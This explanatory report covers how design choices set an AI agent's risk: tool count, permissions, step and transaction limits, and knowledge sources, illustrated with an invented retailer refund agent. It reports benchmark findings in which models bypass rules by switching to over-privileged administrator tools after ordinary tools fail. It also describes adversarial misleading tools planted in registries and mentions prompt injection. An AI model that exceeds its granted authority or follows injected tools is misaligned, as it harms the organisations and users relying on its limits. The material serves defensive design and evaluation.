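# How design choices set the risk of an AI agent before training: tools, steps, transactions and knowledge sources

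## What is decided before an agent is trained

An AI agent is a system in which a language model plans and takes actions over several steps to reach a goal. While a chatbot can explain a shop's refund rules, an agent can also look up the order, check the rules and send the money. At the design stage, before anyone trains, tunes or tests the agent, people decide which tools it may call, how many steps it may take on its own, how many transactions it may commit, and which documents and data it will consult. A transaction here is an action that commits money, goods, data or an obligation and so changes something outside the agent. These design choices limit the harm the agent can do and affect how likely that harm is.

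"Agent" has no agreed definition. The EU's AI Act does not define the term, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains the omission as deliberate, since the Act regulates AI systems whatever their architecture. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates the country's digital and media industries, also found no consensus. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) instead lists common features, chiefly some independent planning, deciding and acting over multiple steps. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) give a more precise test in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a study for the Australian government. They count a system as an agent only if it runs in a loop in which it plans how to make progress, acts through a tool, observes the outcome and repeats. By "plans", they mean that the system produces outputs that would count as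 planning if a person produced them.

### The parts of an agent

Suppose a customer writes to a retailer that a $48 kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. In a typical sequence, the retailer's refund agent makes four tool calls, one of which moves money. The model reads the message and its standing instructions, then requests an order lookup. Software around the model runs the lookup and adds the result, one $48 kettle delivered nine days ago, to the model's input. The model then requests a search of the refund policy, which allows refunds on damaged goods within 30 days. Next it requests a $48 refund, which the payment system issues. Finally, it sends the customer a confirmation and stops.

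The model only produced text, and the surrounding software turned that text into a payment. This is why design choices can affect risk so strongly. If the retailer had never connected a refund tool, neither a mistake by the model nor clever wording from the customer could have produced a payment through it.

Besides the model, the kettle case shows most of an agent's other parts. The instructions are the retailer's text setting out the agent's role and rules. The tools are functions the agent can call to read from or act on another system. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* sorts them into data tools, which fetch information, action tools, which change something, and orchestration tools, which let one agent call another. The order lookup and the policy search are data tools, and the refund and the confirmation are action tools. Memory is information the agent stores and reads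 again later, such as a note that the same customer had a toaster refunded in March.

The refund policy is a knowledge source, a collection of documents or data that the agent consults while working. Retrieval means fetching text from it and giving that text to the model. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025), a risk framework from the Singapore government's technology agency, puts memory and knowledge bases under one heading, and IMDA does much the same. It helps to separate them when considering risk, because memory comes from the agent's own interactions, while other people write and maintain a knowledge source and may let it go out of date.

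Names for the software around the model vary. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) uses "harness" for all of it: prompts, tools, memory and control logic. Reid and colleagues keep "harness" for the part that runs the loop and use "scaffold" for the part that supplies tools and other modules. The underlying split is the same, and *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) gives it a compact notation. The model's learned parameters are θ. Everything around them is Σ, which has four components:

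Σ = (p, m, T, g)

Here p stands for the prompts or system instructions, m for the memory mechanisms and the rules for retrieving from and updating them, T for the set of tools with their interfaces, and g for other control logic, such as routing or safety constraints. Together, θ and Σ determine how the agent acts. Training changes θ. The tool list, step limit and choice of documents are part of Σ, so two retailers can rent the same model and have agents with very different risks.

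### Two meanings of "before training"

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides the development of an AI system into stages. Developers first collect and clean data. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from that data, and in post-training, developers refine it for particular uses. During system integration, they combine the finished model with other components. They then deploy the system and monitor it.

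"Before training" can mean before a laboratory trains the model. A retailer has no say in the decisions made at that point, but they greatly affect agents. Reid and colleagues attribute much of the skill of current agents to targeted training by laboratories, including reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer.

The phrase can also mean the time after the model is finished and before an organisation tunes it or configures an agent on top of it. This second meaning applies to the tool list, the step limit, the transaction limits and the knowledge sources. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes deployment with an example that closely resembles the refund agent, in which one company builds a customer service chatbot on another company's model.

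Many organisations never train the model behind their agent. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams whose agents were already serving real users. Fourteen of the teams (70%) used off-the-shelf models without adjusting the weights. Five used supervised fine-tuning, three of them only for selected clients, and one used models trained by reinforcement learning. Teams explained that tuning takes a lot of work and that they would have to repeat it whenever the provider replaced the model. The sample is small, it grew outward from the researchers' own contacts, and the data stop in November 2025, so 70% is a poor estimate for industry at large, though the teams' reasons for not tuning probably generalise better.

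A team that does not change the model's weights can change little besides Σ and its choice of model. Pan and colleagues found that practitioners get reliability mostly from the design of the whole system. Even a team that plans to tune the model has to design the agent first, because it cannot collect examples of correct tool calls until it knows which tools the agent will have.

Security agencies have come to a similar view. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with five other agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, says that security starts at the design stage. It also warns that organisations often grant overly broad permissions at that stage, such as letting a calendar bot read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. The guidance gives no figures for how often this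 happens, so the claim is best read as the agencies' experience.

### Action-space and autonomy

IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. Action-space is the range of actions the agent can take, including the transactions it can execute. The tools the agent may use, and its permissions on those tools, determine this range. Autonomy is the "degree to which an agent can decide how to act towards a goal", and it depends on the agent's instructions and on how closely people are involved. IMDA illustrates the difference with four versions of a software engineering agent.

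| | Smaller action-space | Larger action-space |
|---|---|---|
| **Less autonomy** | Sees lists of files but needs approval to open any of them; cannot write files or use the web | Browses the web and reads and changes files, but only with approval at each step or along a fixed procedure |
| **More autonomy** | Searches and reads any file to diagnose a fault; cannot write files or reach external systems | Browses the web, writes code, runs tests and releases features and fixes on its own |

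The lower-left agent decides much for itself but can break very little, while the upper-right agent could break a lot, but a person or a procedure controls each change it makes. Counting their tools would not reveal either fact. IMDA points to agents whose main tool is a computer with a browser, and that single tool lets them do nearly everything a person could do at the same desk.

Human involvement also varies, and IMDA describes four levels, from closest to loosest. At the first, a person reviews and approves every action, so a clerk would have to confirm even the lookup of the kettle order. At the second, the agent asks before significant steps, such as a payment, and the person can take over at any time. At the third, it asks only at critical points, such as a payment above a set amount. At the fourth, a person watches the agent work or audits the record afterwards.

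IMDA takes the distinction from a World Economic Forum white paper. Larsen (2025), in *How to build a strong foundation for AI agent evaluation and governance*, summarises that paper and argues that autonomy and authority (the paper's word for action-space) are design choices, not inherent properties of a system. A robot vacuum cleaner has medium autonomy and low authority, whereas a personal assistant with access to someone's accounts needs far more scrutiny. The argument seems right, but software enforces permissions, whereas a model usually follows an instruction to keep to a fixed procedure and sometimes does not. Designers can also enforce some limits on autonomy in software. For example, OpenAI lists a maximum number of turns among the common conditions that end an agent's run.

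Designers do use these limits. Sixteen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had set the sequence of tasks in advance, and the only agent allowed to explore freely ran in a sealed test environment. In the accompanying survey, 68% of deployed agents ran at most 10 steps before a person intervened. Both figures date from 2025, when models were weaker, and teams may have relaxed these limits since.

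### Likelihood and impact

IMDA defines risk as a function of likelihood, the probability that a harm occurs, and impact, its severity if it does. The simplest such function is the product of the two. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the refund agent wrongly pays one refund in 50, at a cost of $60 each, and that one case in a million ends with a corrupted customer database, at a cost of $1.2 million. Each has an expected loss of $1.20 per case. A retailer can absorb the wrong refunds, but a corrupted database could put it out of business. It is therefore useful to assess how each design choice affects likelihood and impact separately.

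An agent's tools and permissions mainly affect the impact of its errors. An agent that can only read a database cannot damage its contents, however badly it errs. The Australian Cyber Security Centre writes that privileges "directly determine the level of risk" an agent can introduce. This is true of the worst case but too strong for risk as a whole, because two agents with equal privileges can err at very different rates. Transaction limits also mainly affect impact. A $500 cap prevents a mistaken refund of $5,000 but does not make mistaken refunds rarer.

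The number of steps an agent takes and the knowledge sources it uses mainly affect how likely it is to make a mistake. Each further step is another decision it could get wrong. An agent that retrieves an outdated rule will tend to apply it, and an open source such as the web adds the chance of prompt injection, in which someone plants text that the model then follows as an instruction. IMDA's list of risk factors groups these matters in broadly the same way, though it lists access to external systems under both likelihood and impact.

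A single design choice can affect both the likelihood and the impact of an error. A long tool list also raises the likelihood, because it gives the model more ways to pick the wrong tool. One wrong page in a knowledge source can also increase the impact by causing the same error in a hundred cases before anyone notices.

Inherent risk is the risk of a design before anyone adds safeguards, and residual risk is what remains after they are added. Khoo and colleagues, who sort controls by whether they reduce impact or likelihood, expect significant residual risk even after several controls. The line between a design and its safeguards is not always clear. IMDA counts limits on tool access among the measures that bound risk, so under its approach a short tool list lowers residual risk. One could equally treat the short list as part of the design and say that the inherent risk was low.

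At the design stage the second reading is more useful. If the agent has a tool that can email any address, the retailer can keep the tool and filter outgoing messages. The inherent risk then doesn't change, and the residual risk depends on the filter working every time. If the retailer drops the tool instead, there are no messages to filter. Similarly, IMDA's general advice is to prefer access controls that make a tool call impossible over prompts that tell the agent not to make it.

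In *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents*, Su, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue that future agents should not depend solely on static access controls or rule-based filters, and that safety should come from the agent's own ability to foresee failures and regulate its behaviour. They have a point about errors that fall within an agent's permissions, such as a wrong $60 refund, which breaks no access rule. But their alternative is a proposed architecture, and an organisation that rents a finished model can adopt only part of it. It would also make harm less likely without limiting how large the harm could be. Their argument is not a reason to grant an agent more access than it needs.

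### The draft design of the refund agent

The invented retailer has a draft. No safeguards are in it yet, so its risk is all inherent.

| Design choice | In the draft | Mainly moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | 30, among them one that can write to the whole customer database and one that can email any address | Impact |
| Steps | Plans up to 20 per case | Likelihood |
| Transactions | Up to 400 refunds a day, each of up to $500, averaging $60 | Impact |
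| Knowledge sources | A reviewed refund policy, a staff wiki that nobody owns, and the open web | Likelihood |

Refunds are a plausible job for an agent. OpenAI gives refund approval as an example of work that requires judgement and exceptions, which fixed rules handle badly. It also advises builders to confirm that a task is of this kind, because otherwise conventional software may be enough. Many refund requests, such as those for an unopened item returned on time with a receipt, probably don't need an agent.

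The Australian Cyber Security Centre is stricter and advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A system that pays out money and can rewrite customer records would probably not meet that standard. Organisations were already using agents for sensitive work when the guidance appeared in May 2026. In the 2025 survey by Pan and colleagues, 69% of deployed agents retrieved confidential data.

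The draft belongs in the lower right of IMDA's grid, with a large action-space and a good deal of autonomy. The cracked kettle case used very little of either. It used four of the 30 tools, four of the 20 steps and one of the three knowledge sources, and sent only one email, to the customer who had placed the order.

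## How the number of tools affects which one the agent picks

The draft refund agent has 30 tools and needed four of them to handle the cracked kettle case. The other 26 can still affect which tool it picks, because the model reads a description of each one before it chooses.

### From description to call

The model receives each tool as a text definition, which gives the tool's name, a sentence or two on what it does, and a schema listing the inputs it accepts. The software around the model places these definitions in the model's context (all the text the model takes in at one time) and usually sends them again on every turn. The model picks a tool by writing its name, then fills in the inputs. For the kettle refund, these would be an order number, an amount of $48 and a reason.

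A correct call therefore depends on three probabilities, where the vertical bar means "given that":

P(correct call) = P(right tool shown) × P(right tool chosen | shown) × P(inputs correct | chosen)

A longer list is more likely to include the tool the agent needs, but it tends to make the agent less likely to choose that tool when it is there. It seems to have much less effect on whether the agent fills in the inputs correctly. *JTPRO* (2026) scored choosing and input-filling separately. When the collection grew from 500 to 1,000 tools, models lost accuracy mainly in choosing, and still filled in the inputs well once they had the right tool. Input errors often have a different cause, such as a schema that requires a date without showing its format. *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, a November 2025 article from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports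 that adding sample calls to the tool definitions raised accuracy on complex inputs from 72% to 90% in internal tests.

Wrong choices often involve tools that resemble each other. Anthropic's engineers give the example of "notification-send-user" and "notification-send-channel". A longer list is likely to hold more such pairs. Suppose the retailer's 30 tools include one that refunds an item and another that refunds a whole order. If a customer bought the $48 kettle and a $90 toaster in one order, using the second tool to refund the kettle would pay out $138. *ToolSearcher* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2026) adds that large collections contain tools that do the same job but need different inputs.

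A long list of tools also takes up space in the model's context. Anthropic's engineers describe a setup with 58 tools from five servers, which are bundles of tools that an agent connects to through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The tool definitions take about 55,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) before the user has typed anything. The number of tools is a poor guide to how much space they take. GitHub's 35 tools take about 26,000 tokens, while Slack's 11 take 21,000. Anthropic has seen definitions reach 134,000 tokens in its own work. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026) reports that the full set at the payments company PayPal took 140,200 tokens, or 70% of a 200,000-token context.

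*Looking Is Not Picking* (Chen, 2026) examined 198 wrong tool choices by small open models. It measured attention, the internal weighting that governs how much each part of the text influences the output. The correct tool drew more attention than any other candidate in 80% of these failures, compared with 21% expected by chance. Moving the correct tool to the front of the list fixed only 18% of the failures. So overlooking the right tool does not explain most of these errors. But a chance rate of 21% implies only about five candidates per request, so the result explains confusion within a short list better than errors with 58 tools.

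### How much accuracy a long list costs

*The 99% Success Paradox* (Repantis, Singh and colleagues at Meta, 2026) reports that a model classified queries by topic less accurately when it was given 100 newsgroup posts instead of 10. Accuracy fell from 66% to 50% with one search method and from 68% to 58% with another. Each figure rests on 50 queries, so the drops amount to eight and five queries. The experiment did not test tools. The paper extends the result to them by analogy and leaves tests with real agents to future work.

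In *HumanMCP*, Laddha, Changbencharoen and colleagues (2026) did use tools, and found a similar drop in accuracy. They gave three small commercial models 500 requests each, with one right tool in every list. The models chose it about 98% of the time from 10 tools, 92% to 94% from 50, and 88% from 100. One of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash, was still right 87% of the time with 500 tools but only 65% with 2,000, so the decline is not steady. All three models were old by late 2026, and a language model wrote the requests, which probably made them cleaner than real ones.

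Training a model with its tools can reverse the effect. In *TimeART* (2026), a study of agents that analyse time series, going from 5 tools to 21 lowered an untrained model's accuracy from 43.5% to 40.3%, but raised the accuracy of a model trained with those tools from 48.5% to 57.1%. Most organisations, though, rent a model that has already been trained without their own tools.

### How long the shortlist should be

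A common remedy is to rank the tools by how well they match each request and show the model only the top few. A shortlist of K tools from a registry of N is less likely to miss the right one when K is larger. But a larger K also makes a hit weaker evidence that the ranking works, because a random list of that length is also more likely to contain the right tool.

The Meta researchers who wrote *The 99% Success Paradox* built a measure on this observation, and some of them later applied it to the length of tool lists. In *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026), Repantis, Gawde and colleagues compare the observed success rate with the rate that random selection would achieve:

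bits over random = log₂(P_observed / P_random)

Success here means that the shortlist includes the right tool. When only one tool is right, a random shortlist of K tools from a registry of N succeeds with probability P_random = K/N. Each bit of the score represents a doubling of the success rate over chance. If the registry has 500 tools and the shortlist always includes the right one, showing three tools gives a P_random of 3/500, or 0.6%, and a score of log₂(1/0.006), about 7.4 bits. Showing 100 tools raises P_random to 20% and lowers the score to about 2.3 bits.

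The measure scores the list of tools shown to the model, not the model's choice from it. Showing every tool always scores 0 bits, even if the model then chooses perfectly. A score of 0 therefore does not predict that an agent would fail, although *The 99% Success Paradox* calls the 58-tool setup a "collapse" because of that score.

The Meta team then used the measure to train a small program that sets the length of the list for each request. The program goes down the ranked tools one at a time, choosing at each whether to stop or continue. Training rewards it more for finding the right tool in a short list than in a long one. The team ran its tests on three public benchmarks, with registries of 20 to 3,251 tools. On the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, which has 370 tools, the program's lists averaged 7.4 tools and included the right one for 90.3% of requests, compared with 90.8% for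 a fixed list of 50.

These percentages measure only how often the right tool was available. To see whether a model would choose it, the team gave lists to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and made it pick exactly one tool for each of 120 requests. They retrained the program that produces the lists for this test, and its new lists were much shorter.

| Shortlist | Right tool shown | Chosen, when shown | Chosen, over all requests |
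|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, 2.2 tools on average | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |
| Always five tools | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |
| Always one tool | 65.0% | 100% | 65.0% |

The adaptive lists' advantage, 93.1% against 87.1%, counts only requests where the right tool was in the list. Over all 120 requests, the fixed list of five tools led to two more correct choices. The comparison also overstates the adaptive lists' advantage because they left out the right tool more often on harder requests, which were then excluded. On the 23 requests where the right tool ranked second to fifth, Claude chose correctly 76.8% of the time from adaptive lists that contained it, and 60.9% of the time from the fixed list. But the adaptive lists contained it only 62.3% of the time, so they led to a correct choice on about 11 of the 23 requests, against 14 for the fixed list.

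Short lists did worst on hard requests. On ToolBench, a benchmark where the team ranked 50 candidates at a time, a fixed list of five included the right tool for 64.7% of all requests, and the adaptive lists included it for 61.9%. When the right tool ranked between sixth and twentieth, the list of five could never include it, and the adaptive lists did so only 16.7% of the time. A fixed list of twenty included the right tool for 77.3% of all requests. A shortlist can be no better than the ranking used to build it, as Laddha and colleagues also found with their 2,000 tools. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose correctly 65% of the time from the full set, 76% from ten tools that a good search method had selected, and 59% from ten that a simple keyword search had selected.

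A missing tool and a wrong choice also have different consequences. An agent that finds no suitable tool may hand the case to a person if it has that option, whereas the Meta test required a choice every time. In a system that pays out money, handing over a case usually costs much less than calling the wrong tool.

### When someone adds misleading tools

The tools in all these tests had accurate descriptions, but agents that draw on public registries may also encounter tools with misleading ones. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh, 2025) presents LLMCert-T, a statistical method for placing an upper bound on how often an agent picks a suitable tool under those conditions.

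Their standard test starts with 300 honest tools. A search component shows the model ten, and the model picks one. In each round, the test adds five misleading tools to the pool, which either seem more authoritative than the real ones or crowd them out of the list with near-copies. New ones replace them in the next round, adapted to what the agent last chose. A trial lasts ten rounds and counts as a success only if the agent picks a suitable tool in every round:

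Z = J₁ × J₂ × … × J₁₀

Each J is 1 for a suitable choice and 0 otherwise, so a single mistake makes Z equal 0. After 1,000 trials, the method counts the successes and computes the highest success probability consistent with that count at 95% confidence.

For the two most damaging kinds of misleading tool, this ceiling was about 20%, meaning that the agent's true chance of getting through all ten rounds without a mistake is very probably no higher than that. After a single round the ceiling was higher, at 50% to 55%, which is a fairer comparison with the models' 71% to 77% accuracy without misleading tools. If the rounds were independent, a 50% chance of success in each would leave about one chance in a thousand of getting through all ten, so the failures must cluster on certain requests while the agent handles others correctly in every round.

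Better search would fix only part of this problem. When Yeon and colleagues put a suitable tool on every list, the ceiling against the authoritative-looking tools rose to 43%, so the model often chose a misleading tool even when a suitable one was on the list. None of the five defences they tried raised the ceiling above 50% for either kind of tool.

The tests covered four open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems of 2026, which may well resist better. The ceiling also holds only for the kind of misleading tools in the test, so even a high ceiling would not show that an agent is safe, though a low one is good evidence of weakness. The result matters to the retailer mainly if it connects its agent to tools that outsiders publish. If its own staff write and approve all 30 tools, an outsider can't easily add another.

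### Tool search and newer models

AI laboratories now offer shortlisting as a built-in feature called tool search. The model starts with a search tool and perhaps a few common tools. When it needs another tool, it writes a query, and the software adds the matching definitions to its context. OpenAI's *Tool search* describes a version for GPT-5.4 and later models. If a developer groups tools, the model at first sees only each group's name and description. If a tool is ungrouped, the model sees its name and description from the start, and the software adds only the schema later. Deferring only the schema saves tokens but probably does little to stop the model from confusing tools with similar names.

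Anthropic's engineers reported that in internal tests with large tool libraries, tool search raised Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 49% to 74% and the newer Opus 4.5's from 79.5% to 88.1%. VentureBeat reported that when OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 on 250 tasks with 36 servers connected, tool search cut token use by 47% but left accuracy unchanged. The tests differ, so these figures do not establish a trend, but they suggest that stronger models gain less accuracy from a shorter list of tools.

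*Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, late 2026) reports similar results. It tested three open models on 119 tasks each in a simulated company with 42 tools. In one condition, the model saw all 42 tools. In another, a small routing model showed it an average of between two and three.

| Model | Success, all 42 tools shown | Success, shortlist shown |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 86.6% | 86.6% |
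| Nemotron 3 Nano | 36.1% | 56.3% |

*Tool Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents* (Partee, Stevens and colleagues, 2026) compared a fixed list of 100 tools with search over the same 100, on office tasks that spanned several applications. Only the weakest model clearly benefited from search. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 273 of 327 sessions with the list and 276 with search. Claude Sonnet 5 completed 76 of 81 with the list and 74 with search. Search reduced the total cost by 13.6%. The researchers work for Arcade, which sells the search system, so their finding of no gain in accuracy is more convincing than it would be from a rival.

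Vendors' rules of thumb set lower limits than this evidence suggests. IBM's *Tooling & scalability considerations* warns that accuracy falls once an agent has 10 or more tools, but gives no measurements. Anthropic's documentation puts the threshold at 30 to 50. No single number can hold for every model and set of tools. IBM's advice to merge near-duplicate tools is sound however many tools there are, because it removes the pairs the agent could confuse.

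### Tools shown and tools granted

A shortlist limits which tools the model has descriptions of at a given moment, but not which tools the agent has permission to call. Anthropic's engineers present keeping these permissions as a benefit of tool search, which saves tokens "while maintaining access to your full tool library". OpenAI's version also lets the model call a tool as soon as a search loads it. Showing the model fewer tools makes it less likely to pick the wrong one, but the worst the agent can do stays the same because its permissions haven't changed.

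Arcade's system separates the tools an agent is allowed to use from the tools the model sees. The organisation approves a list of tools for the agent, and search ranks only the tools on that list to decide which ones to show the model. The software then checks each call against the list and the user's consent.

Suppose the retailer cuts the refund agent's 30 tools to six: order lookup, delivery tracking, policy search, refund, email, and handover to a member of staff. The gain in accuracy may be small with a strong current model, since two of Rai's three models handled 42 tools well, but it could be large with a small, cheap model. The retailer doesn't need tool search for six tools, because Partee and colleagues estimate that a fixed list is cheaper below about 25 to 28. The handover tool matters because some customers will want an exchange or a repair, which the other five tools can't provide.

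The effect on the worst case depends on whether the retailer also withdraws permission for the other 24 tools.

| | 30 granted, 30 shown | 30 granted, 6 shown | 6 granted, 6 shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection errors | Most likely | Less likely | Less likely |
| Authority to rewrite the customer database | Yes | Yes | No |
| Authority to email any address | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the middle column, the model isn't shown the database tool, but the agent still has permission to use it. A search could bring the tool back, or the model could read about it in a document and call it by name, and the call would go through unless the software rejected it. Removing the permission prevents this. The last row doesn't change because the agent needs the email tool to send confirmations, and that tool accepts any address no matter how few other tools the agent has.

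## What each tool permits the agent to do

The refund agent now has six tools instead of 30, but the number of tools is a poor measure of risk because tools differ so much in what they permit. An agent with a single tool that operates a computer can change records in every system where its account has permission, while an agent with 20 read-only tools can't change any.

### Reading, writing and reach

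IMDA sorts tools partly by the systems they reach. A sandboxed tool runs in a sealed environment and cannot affect any other system. An internal tool works on the organisation's own systems, and an external tool connects to someone else's. IMDA also distinguishes tools that can only read from a system from those that can write to it, meaning change something there. How narrow a tool is also matters. A narrow tool does one job on one kind of record, while a general tool lets the model choose the action and the record.

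Here are the refund agent's six tools, with the database tool that the retailer removed.

| Tool | Reads or writes | Reaches | Narrow or general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order lookup | Reads | Internal | Narrow |
| Delivery tracking | Reads | External (the courier) | Narrow |
| Policy search | Reads | Internal | Narrow |
| Refund | Writes | External (the payment system) | Narrow |
| Handover to staff | Writes | Internal | Narrow |
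| Email | Writes | External | General: any text to any address |
| Database tool (removed) | Writes | Internal | General: any customer record |

The email and database tools deserve attention first because only they are both general and able to write. Whether the retailer can undo a write also matters, since staff can correct a note on an order but cannot recall an email.

Reading is safer than writing, but it still carries risks. An agent that can read personal data can leak it, and IMDA adds that the risk rises if the agent's memory keeps such data between sessions. Looking something up on an external service also sends information out, even if it is only a tracking number. One risk that Khoo and colleagues list is that an agent overwhelms a database with repeated queries, which it could do with read access alone.

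### Capabilities instead of tools

In a framework from GovTech Singapore, Khoo and colleagues propose assessing an agent's capabilities instead of its individual tools. They define capabilities as the actions the agent can take on its own with the tools and resources it has. Their list includes sending official communications, making business transactions, searching the internet, operating a computer, running code, and managing files and data.

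Their first reason is that tools and actions do not match one to one. They name four products that all search the web, and a single GitHub connection that lets an agent both read proposed code changes and commit code. Separate rules for every product would soon be out of date, and might treat two search tools differently for no good reason. Second, they argue that looking at capabilities lets an organisation scrutinise risky systems more closely and approve simple ones with little review. Third, they say a manager with no technical training can judge "this agent can make payments" more easily than a product name.

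Removing a tool does not always remove the actions it allowed. If the retailer withdraws the database tool but leaves the agent a tool that runs code on a server where the database password is stored, the agent can still rewrite customer records. Counting the agent's tools would therefore suggest a reduction in its capabilities that has not happened.

The argument about scrutiny is weaker as they put it. They write that systems with more capabilities are inherently riskier, but counting capabilities has the same flaw as counting tools. One capability on their list, computer use, also lets an agent send messages, buy things and edit files. Another, file and data management, covers both reading and changing data, so an assessor still has to record separately whether the agent can change data.

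### Least privilege

Least privilege is the rule that an agent gets only the access its task requires. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains why developers often break it. Agents are useful because they can improvise, which tempts developers to hand over a broad set of tools and passwords at the start. The paper applies the rule at five levels, and the refund agent can illustrate each:

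- **Tool inventory.** The agent has no database tool.
- **Invocation.** The agent may call the refund tool only when the case has reached the point of paying.
- **Argument.** The software limits what the agent can enter. It takes the email address from the order record, and the model writes only the message.
- **Data.** The order lookup returns the item, price and delivery date, and leaves out the customer's card details.
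- **Delegation.** If the agent passes delivery tracking to a second agent, that agent cannot issue refunds.

Restrictions at the argument level solve the problem of the email tool, because the agent needs the tool but never needs to choose the recipient. IMDA describes a thorough use of restrictions at the data level at Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong. The company's payroll agent works with reference codes, while salaries and bank account numbers stay inside protected hardware that the agent cannot read.

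Some newer systems narrow an agent's access while it works, for example by filtering the tools at each step or by deriving permissions from the wording of the request. According to *Authorization Architectures*, deriving permissions from the wording is risky because requests can be ambiguous and someone who manipulates the prompt may obtain wider permissions than the task needs.

### Whether agents pick the weaker tool

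Privileges an agent doesn't need would matter less if agents reliably chose the least powerful tool that could do the job. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do. Its benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 scenarios in eight fields, including business, healthcare and databases. Each scenario gives the agent a task and six tools, any of which could complete the task alone, though three are more powerful than the task requires. Two language models checked that every tool was sufficient, and human reviewers then discarded doubtful cases.

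In one scenario, a user asks the agent to enrol a student in a course for which the student has met all the prerequisites. The ordinary tools go through the adviser, the registrar or the course software. The more powerful tools include an administrator tool that bypasses the enrolment rules. A small model, Qwen3-4B, tried the adviser tool, received a message that the service was temporarily unavailable, and switched to the administrator tool. The student was enrolled, so a test that scored only task completion would have counted this as a success.

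That temporary error was deliberate. Every ordinary tool fails on the agent's first call and works on the second, while the powerful tools work on the first call. The agent has five turns. Yang and colleagues count a case as over-privileged if the agent uses a powerful tool while an ordinary one that would do the job is still available. The table gives the share of such cases for six of the eleven models, overall and for three of the five kinds of excess power. The overall figures for the first four models are weighted averages of their results for each kind.

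| Model | All cases | Used administrator powers | Bypassed a check or approval | Affected more users or systems than asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 2.6% | 3.6% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 14.4% | 5.2% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.5% | 27.3% | 21.6% | 6.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 42.4% | 45.7% | 13.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 72.7% | 74.1% | 28.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 83.5% | 87.1% | 37.4% |

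Six of the eleven models used an over-powerful tool in more than 30% of cases. The two smallest did worst, but Qwen3.5-397B, which is about fifty times as large as Qwen3-8B, also exceeded 30%, so size does not fully explain the differences. In the business scenarios, which include online retail, the rates ranged from zero for Claude 4.6 Sonnet to 61.8% for Qwen3-8B. A retailer's choice of model therefore greatly affects how often its agent would use an over-powerful tool.

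Tool failures account for much of the problem. GPT-5.2 used a powerful tool in 53 cases, but it was the agent's first choice in only five. The agent had already tried one ordinary tool in 13 cases and two in 35. The rates in the table therefore describe agents working with unreliable tools, and would probably be lower if the tools worked. Yang and colleagues suggest that repeated errors make agents less confident in the ordinary tools, though they leave the mechanism to later research. Their standard prompt also told agents that they could try other tools after a failure, so the mistake was switching to a powerful one.

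General safety training did not fix this. Yang and colleagues trained two small models with a published method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests. One model's score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its use of over-powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. The other's score for harmful behaviour fell from 67.4% to 10.5%, but its use of over-powerful tools fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. Learning to refuse harmful requests does not teach an agent to handle a harmless one, such as enrolling a student, any differently.

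They also tried a prompt that told agents to prefer tools with minimal privileges, and to retry at the same level before moving up. Agents then chose over-privileged tools less often, but the effect weakened once ordinary tools began to fail, which is when agents were most likely to choose over-privileged ones. Labels on the tools might help more. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) notes that the Model Context Protocol already lets a tool's publisher attach hints about the tool's effects, but reports finding no earlier evaluation of whether agents use them.

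Training aimed directly at the problem worked better. Yang and colleagues first trained three small models to imitate 1,994 worked examples in which an agent compared the tools' permissions and distinguished temporary errors from real limits. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts. The agent earned 1 point if it finished with ordinary tools alone and 0.3 if it turned to a powerful tool after trying all three ordinary ones, and it lost a point if it turned to one sooner. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%. The other two models ended at 39.7% and 18.9%, and the one at 18.9% was a version trained to reason at length before acting. The models' scores on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and tool selection stayed between 95.8% and 100.2% of their earlier levels.

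These gains may overstate what the training would achieve elsewhere. In both training and the test, ordinary tools failed once and then worked, so the models may have partly learned that a second try succeeds, whereas a real outage can last an hour. The test was also a simulation with only six interchangeable tools. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) proposes a related method that penalises an agent only for using more authority than its task requires. An agent asked to edit a file, for example, loses no points for writing to it.

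Training and the choice of model both change the risk. But even after training, Qwen3-8B used an over-powerful tool in more than a quarter of cases. If the retailer removes the administrator tool, and no other tool gives the same power, that rate falls to zero for any model.

### Instructions and access rules

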